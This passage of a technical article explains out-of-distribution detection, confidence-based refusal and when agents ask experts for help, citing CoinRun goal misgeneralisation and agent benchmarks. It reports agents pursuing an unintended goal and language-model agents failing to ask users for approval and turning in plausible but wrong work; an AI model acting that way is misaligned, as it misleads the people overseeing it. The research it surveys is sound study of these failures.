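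An ordinary OOD benchmark can hide this problem. With iNaturalist as the OOD data, energy was better than confidence at separating all ID images from OOD images, but the two scores were about equally good at separating *correctly classified* ID images from OOD images. Energy's advantage came from giving higher scores to misclassified ID images. This improves the benchmark result, but a user of the classifier would not want it.

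SIRC keeps the softmax score and adjusts it only when the features look unusual. Let *u* be the number of standard deviations by which an image's feature score lies above the ID average. With confidence as the softmax score and the default settings, the combined score is

$$C = -(1 - \text{confidence})\left(1 + e^{-(u+3)}\right).$$

An image with confidence 0.9 and an average feature score gets a SIRC score of −0.105. If its feature score is five standard deviations below average, it gets −0.84, the same as an image with an average feature score and a confidence of only 0.20. For most ID images the exponential term is small, so SIRC ranks them almost as confidence would, and an unreliable feature score makes the ranking only slightly worse. On images from colonoscopy videos, the feature score in the table was worse than guessing, but adding it to entropy raised the share of accepted OOD images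 by less than one percentage point.

### The best rule for refusing

Xia and Bouganis designed their formula by intuition. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived the best possible rule. The user chooses the share *T* of ID inputs that the system must accept, and a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for accepting OOD inputs. The system should then minimise

$$(1 - w) \times \text{error rate on accepted ID inputs} + w \times \text{share of OOD inputs accepted}.$$

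The prevalence of OOD inputs does not appear here, because the user weighs two rates instead of counting mistakes. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier mislabels input *x* if it is ID, and let *L*(*x*) be the likelihood ratio of the whole input, with ID on top. The best rule accepts the inputs with the lowest values of

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{wT}{1 - w} \cdot \frac{1}{L(x)}.$$

The reason is similar to the proof of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of *x* under the ID distribution and *c*(*x*) the probability that the system accepts it. Under the OOD distribution, *x* has probability *p*(*x*)/*L*(*x*). If the system accepts exactly a share *T* of ID inputs, the quantity to minimise is

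$$\sum_x p(x)\,c(x)\left[\frac{(1 - w)\,r(x)}{T} + \frac{w}{L(x)}\right].$$

The system has to fill its quota of ID inputs, and it incurs the least loss by choosing the inputs with the smallest bracket. Multiplying the bracket by *T*/(1 − *w*) gives *s*(*x*).

Take *w* = 0.5 and *T* = 0.9, so that *s* = *r* + 0.9/*L*. The values below are invented.

| Input | Chance of a wrong label if ID, *r* | Likelihood ratio, *L* | *s* |
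|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | 0.02 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Dog with its face hidden | 0.45 | 100 | 0.46 |
| Aeroplane that resembles a dog | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.82 |

With the combined score, a system can accept the clear dog and reject both doubtful images. Confidence alone cannot separate the clear dog from the aeroplane, and the likelihood ratio alone cannot separate it from the other dog.

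The classifier's confidence estimates *r*, but *L* depends on the OOD source. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn a near-optimal rule for every possible OOD source from ID data alone, extending a similar result for OOD detection by Fang and colleagues. Their method, POSCOD, therefore also uses unlabelled inputs that mix ID and OOD, such as a log of what a deployed system has received. It trains a second classifier to tell the known ID data from the mixed inputs, then corrects for the ID inputs among them.

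The next table gives their results for ImageNet with *w* = 0.5. Each figure is the quantity being minimised, averaged over all values of *T*, so lower is better.

| OOD dataset | Confidence alone | Estimated likelihood ratio alone | Both, combined by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.5% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| NINCO | 13.6% | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| iNaturalist | 9.4% | 12.7% | 4.2% |
| Textures | 12.2% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
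| OpenImage-O | 11.1% | 15.7% | 6.5% |

The combination cut the risk by roughly half or more. The likelihood ratio alone was worse than confidence on four of the five datasets, because it accepts familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

These conditions favour POSCOD because half of the images in its unlabelled mixture were OOD and came from the same dataset as the OOD test images. If one input in 1,000 were OOD, a developer would need to log a million inputs to collect 1,000 OOD examples. The rule could also work much worse on a new source, as Lee and Kang found for a detector they had fitted to other OOD datasets.

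Refusing low-confidence inputs can also fail when the classes stay the same but the images change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under increasing cloud, blur and similar changes. On heavily altered images, refusing the least confident 10% no longer improved accuracy, and for the most overconfident models it reduced accuracy. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found a similar decline on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital system. In these cases, a system can keep accepting most inputs with high confidence while its error rate rises.

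### An agent that asks for help too late

An agent that acts over many steps can ask for help when it is uncertain instead of refusing the task. The timing of the request matters, because help may be of little use once the agent has made a mistake.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the far right in the standard levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In this example of what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, the agents had learned to move right, which had always earned the reward in training.

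In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help would solve the problem. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and a second, "expert" agent with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with a moved coin. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the next action.

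The agent asked for help when its action probabilities looked uncertain. One trigger was a low probability for the top action, which is calculated the same way as a classifier's confidence. The other four used the highest logit, the probability or logit of the chosen action, or the entropy. Trinh and colleagues set the cutoffs using scores from the training levels. For example, a cutoff at the 20th percentile led the agent to ask on about 20% of steps. They compared methods at equal rates of asking, since an agent that always asked would take only the expert's actions.

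With each of the five triggers, the agent collected more coins than when it never asked for help, even if it asked rarely, and the triggers did not differ significantly. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the moved coin, and seldom when it met the coin. Action confidence measures how strongly the agent prefers one move. Next to the moved coin, the agent still strongly preferred to keep going right, but at the wall, where training levels had always ended, it no longer had a clearly preferred move.

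Asking at random times did significantly better than all five triggers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that random requests bring in the expert earlier. If an agent asks on a random 10% of steps and takes 20 steps to reach the coin, it has an 88% chance of asking at least once on the way. An agent that uses a confidence trigger could ask at the same overall rate but make all its requests at the wall.

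They also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map training observations close to a central point and flags observations that land far from it. On the raw game images, it barely beat the confidence triggers, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. On the agent's internal features, it did better, but only about as well as asking for help at random, and its requests were unrelated to the appearance of the coin.

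To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies directly on the test levels, which a real developer could not do. On each step, the helper chose between the original agent and the expert. One helper received the game image and the other the original agent's features.

| Helper's input | Steps with a request, coin visible | Steps with a request, coin not visible |
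|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both helpers beat every other method, including the expert playing alone. The helper given the game image learned to ask for help when the coin appeared. The helper given the agent's features asked for help near ledges, where the coin often was, even when no coin was there.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. Moving right was enough to earn the reward, so the network did not need to track the coin during training. If they are right, no score computed from those features could detect that the coin had moved, just as no score could separate digits from ankle boots in Pearce and colleagues' network. But the evidence is indirect. The features might contain the coin's position in a form that the helper did not learn to use, especially since asking for help near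 ledges already worked well. Training a classifier to predict the coin's position from the features would be a more direct test.

### Asking for help in other environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the test to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They penalized the agent for every step the expert took and averaged the results over a range of penalties. They chose cutoffs by simulation, because a developer may not have the expert or the new environment in advance. In the simulation, a half-trained agent stood in for the struggling agent and the fully trained agent for the expert.

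None of the 23 methods was the best in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen by the same simulation, still did surprisingly well. Triggers based on the action probabilities or logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, so the advantage that anomaly detection had in CoinRun did not hold generally. Helpers trained on the test environment did better in 15 environments when they received the raw observation. This is consistent with the explanation for CoinRun, since an agent trained to act alone may not develop features that reveal when it needs help.

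The confidence signal looks more useful in some tests of language models. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) had a small model choose actions in text-based household tasks and passed a step to a larger model when the small one was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is high when the model gives low probability to the words of its chosen action.

| Method | Tasks completed |
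|---|---|
| Small model (Qwen3-80B) alone | 68.3% |
| Small model, random steps passed on | 77.0% |
| Small model, uncertain steps passed on | 80.8% |
| Large model (GPT-5.2) alone | 78.3% |

Passing about 15% of steps to the large model was enough to match its performance. But passing steps on at random times achieved about 70% of the improvement, and the remaining difference of 3.8 points is not much larger than the sampling error. The small model's requests for help also came late, clustering towards the end of failing attempts, where it became more uncertain as it went further wrong.

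Even a good measure of an agent's uncertainty is not enough to decide when it should ask an expert for help, because the benefit also depends on the expert's accuracy. If the agent and the expert each have a 60% chance of choosing correctly, asking does not improve the odds. If the agent has an 80% chance and the expert 99%, asking raises the chance of a correct choice by 19 percentage points, although the agent is less uncertain than in the first case. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point and adds that help is most valuable before the agent takes an action it cannot undo.

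Language-model agents can also decide to ask a question without using a numerical cutoff. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), most leading models did not ask when they lacked information, and produced plausible but wrong work. Training a smaller model with a reward for well-chosen questions improved its questions and its results, including on kinds of task it had not trained on. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that every model it tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging whether a proposed action needed approval. A developer who tests only a model's judgement would therefore overestimate how often it will ask users.

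### Good ranking, slow alarms

*OOD-RL-Bench* measures when detectors raise alarms. An agent lands a simulated spacecraft, and a fault begins a third of the way through each 500-step run, which leaves 334 steps to detect it. The faults include noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and gradual changes in how the craft moves. None of the eight detectors uses softmax confidence, but their results show how the usual measures of detection can disagree.

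The table gives averages over nine kinds of fault. The last column is the share of fault-free scores that would raise an alarm if the threshold were set to catch 95% of the scores recorded during a fault.

| What the detector checks | AUROC | Delay before the first alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 steps | 38% |
| Patterns over a short window of time | 0.839 | 49 steps | 38% |
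| How common the state is in normal runs | 0.730 | 163 steps | 61% |
| Distance from the average normal state | 0.649 | 109 steps | 74% |

The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score seen in a set of normal runs. A lower threshold would give faster alarms but more false ones. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 99% of normal 500-step runs would contain at least one.

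A detector with a high AUROC could still raise many false alarms. For the stuck engine control, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.919, but catching 95% of the faulty scores would also flag 51% of the normal ones.

The benchmark also showed that some detectors' scores rise during a run even when nothing is wrong, which can make a detector look better than it is. One detector had an AUROC of 0.812 at separating late steps from early steps in runs without any fault, but its average AUROC was only 0.539 at separating faulty runs from normal runs at the same step. All these results come from one agent in one simple environment, so the ranking of detectors may not hold elsewhere.

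### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer can also use average confidence to estimate how accurate a classifier is on a whole set of unlabelled images, such as thousands from a new hospital or camera. This does not require detecting whether any single image is out-of-distribution. The classes are the same as before, so every image has a right answer.

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new images. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that this was usually too optimistic, and that the *change* in average confidence was a better guide. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) writes the improved estimate as a formula, which in the terms used here is

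$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{ID accuracy} - \text{mean confidence gap}.$$

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of ID images, and its average confidence is 95% on those images and 85% on the new ones. The simple estimate of its accuracy on the new images is 85%. The mean gap is 10 points, so the improved estimate is 90% minus 10 points, or 80%. Subtracting the gap from the ID accuracy corrects for the classifier's overconfidence if it is equally overconfident on the new images.

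The mean gap is a poor guide to how well a detector separates individual inputs, but here its size is what matters. With 10,000 images in each group, a gap of 0.02 would be clear evidence of a change, even if the two histograms overlapped almost completely.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues estimated accuracy using a confidence threshold instead of average confidence. They set the threshold so that the share of ID images above it equaled the ID accuracy, then used the share of new images above it as the estimated accuracy on those images. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. They also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift, so each one relies on assumptions about how the data will change.

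Average confidence can also help a developer choose between models. *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compared a large collection of models on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles. The models' average confidence and their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.829, where 1 would mean the same order. Tu and colleagues warn that a model can be confident and wrong if it favours one class. If only a tenth of the images showed dogs, a model that called every image a dog with 99% confidence would have an accuracy of just 10%. Their measure therefore also includes whether the predictions are spread over the classes in plausible proportions. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines the same two kinds of information.

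The estimate would have failed badly in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), which tested classifiers on new subtypes of known classes, as if a network had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three of the four datasets, but average confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four. Subtracting the mean gap would therefore have overestimated accuracy by at least 13 points on those three datasets. Individual confidences also became worse at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROC falling by 0.15 to 0.18.

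A fall in average confidence is a good reason to investigate, but a steady average is weak evidence that accuracy has not fallen. Labelling a random sample is more reliable. With 400 labelled images, a developer can estimate accuracy to within about five percentage points.

### Safety claims and confident pursuit of a wrong goal

If a detector flags all 300 images in a random sample from one OOD source, its developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 1% of images from that source. The developer can also measure how many alarms the system raises on its current inputs, and whether its requests for help improve results more than the same number of requests made at random.

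None of these results extends to an OOD source that the developer did not test. They also cannot show that an agent that seems confident is pursuing the intended goal. The CoinRun agent's confidence reflected how strongly it preferred to move right, and it would have been just as confident if its developers had wanted it to move right.

More tests on the training levels would not have revealed the problem. The coin was always at the far right in those levels, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end of the level can behave identically and give the same action probabilities. Only levels with the coin somewhere else can distinguish them. A detector might flag such a level as unfamiliar, but a person would still have to watch what the agent does there.

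Changing the training levels addressed the cause more directly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later collect it wherever it appeared. This works only if the developer knows which two goals training has failed to separate. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a harder problem, predicting how an agent will behave in new environments from how it was trained. It trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

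Even tests of behaviour need a suitable comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The first figure does not by itself show that the ordinary agent was seeking the coin more often than not, because an agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it on the way to the wall.
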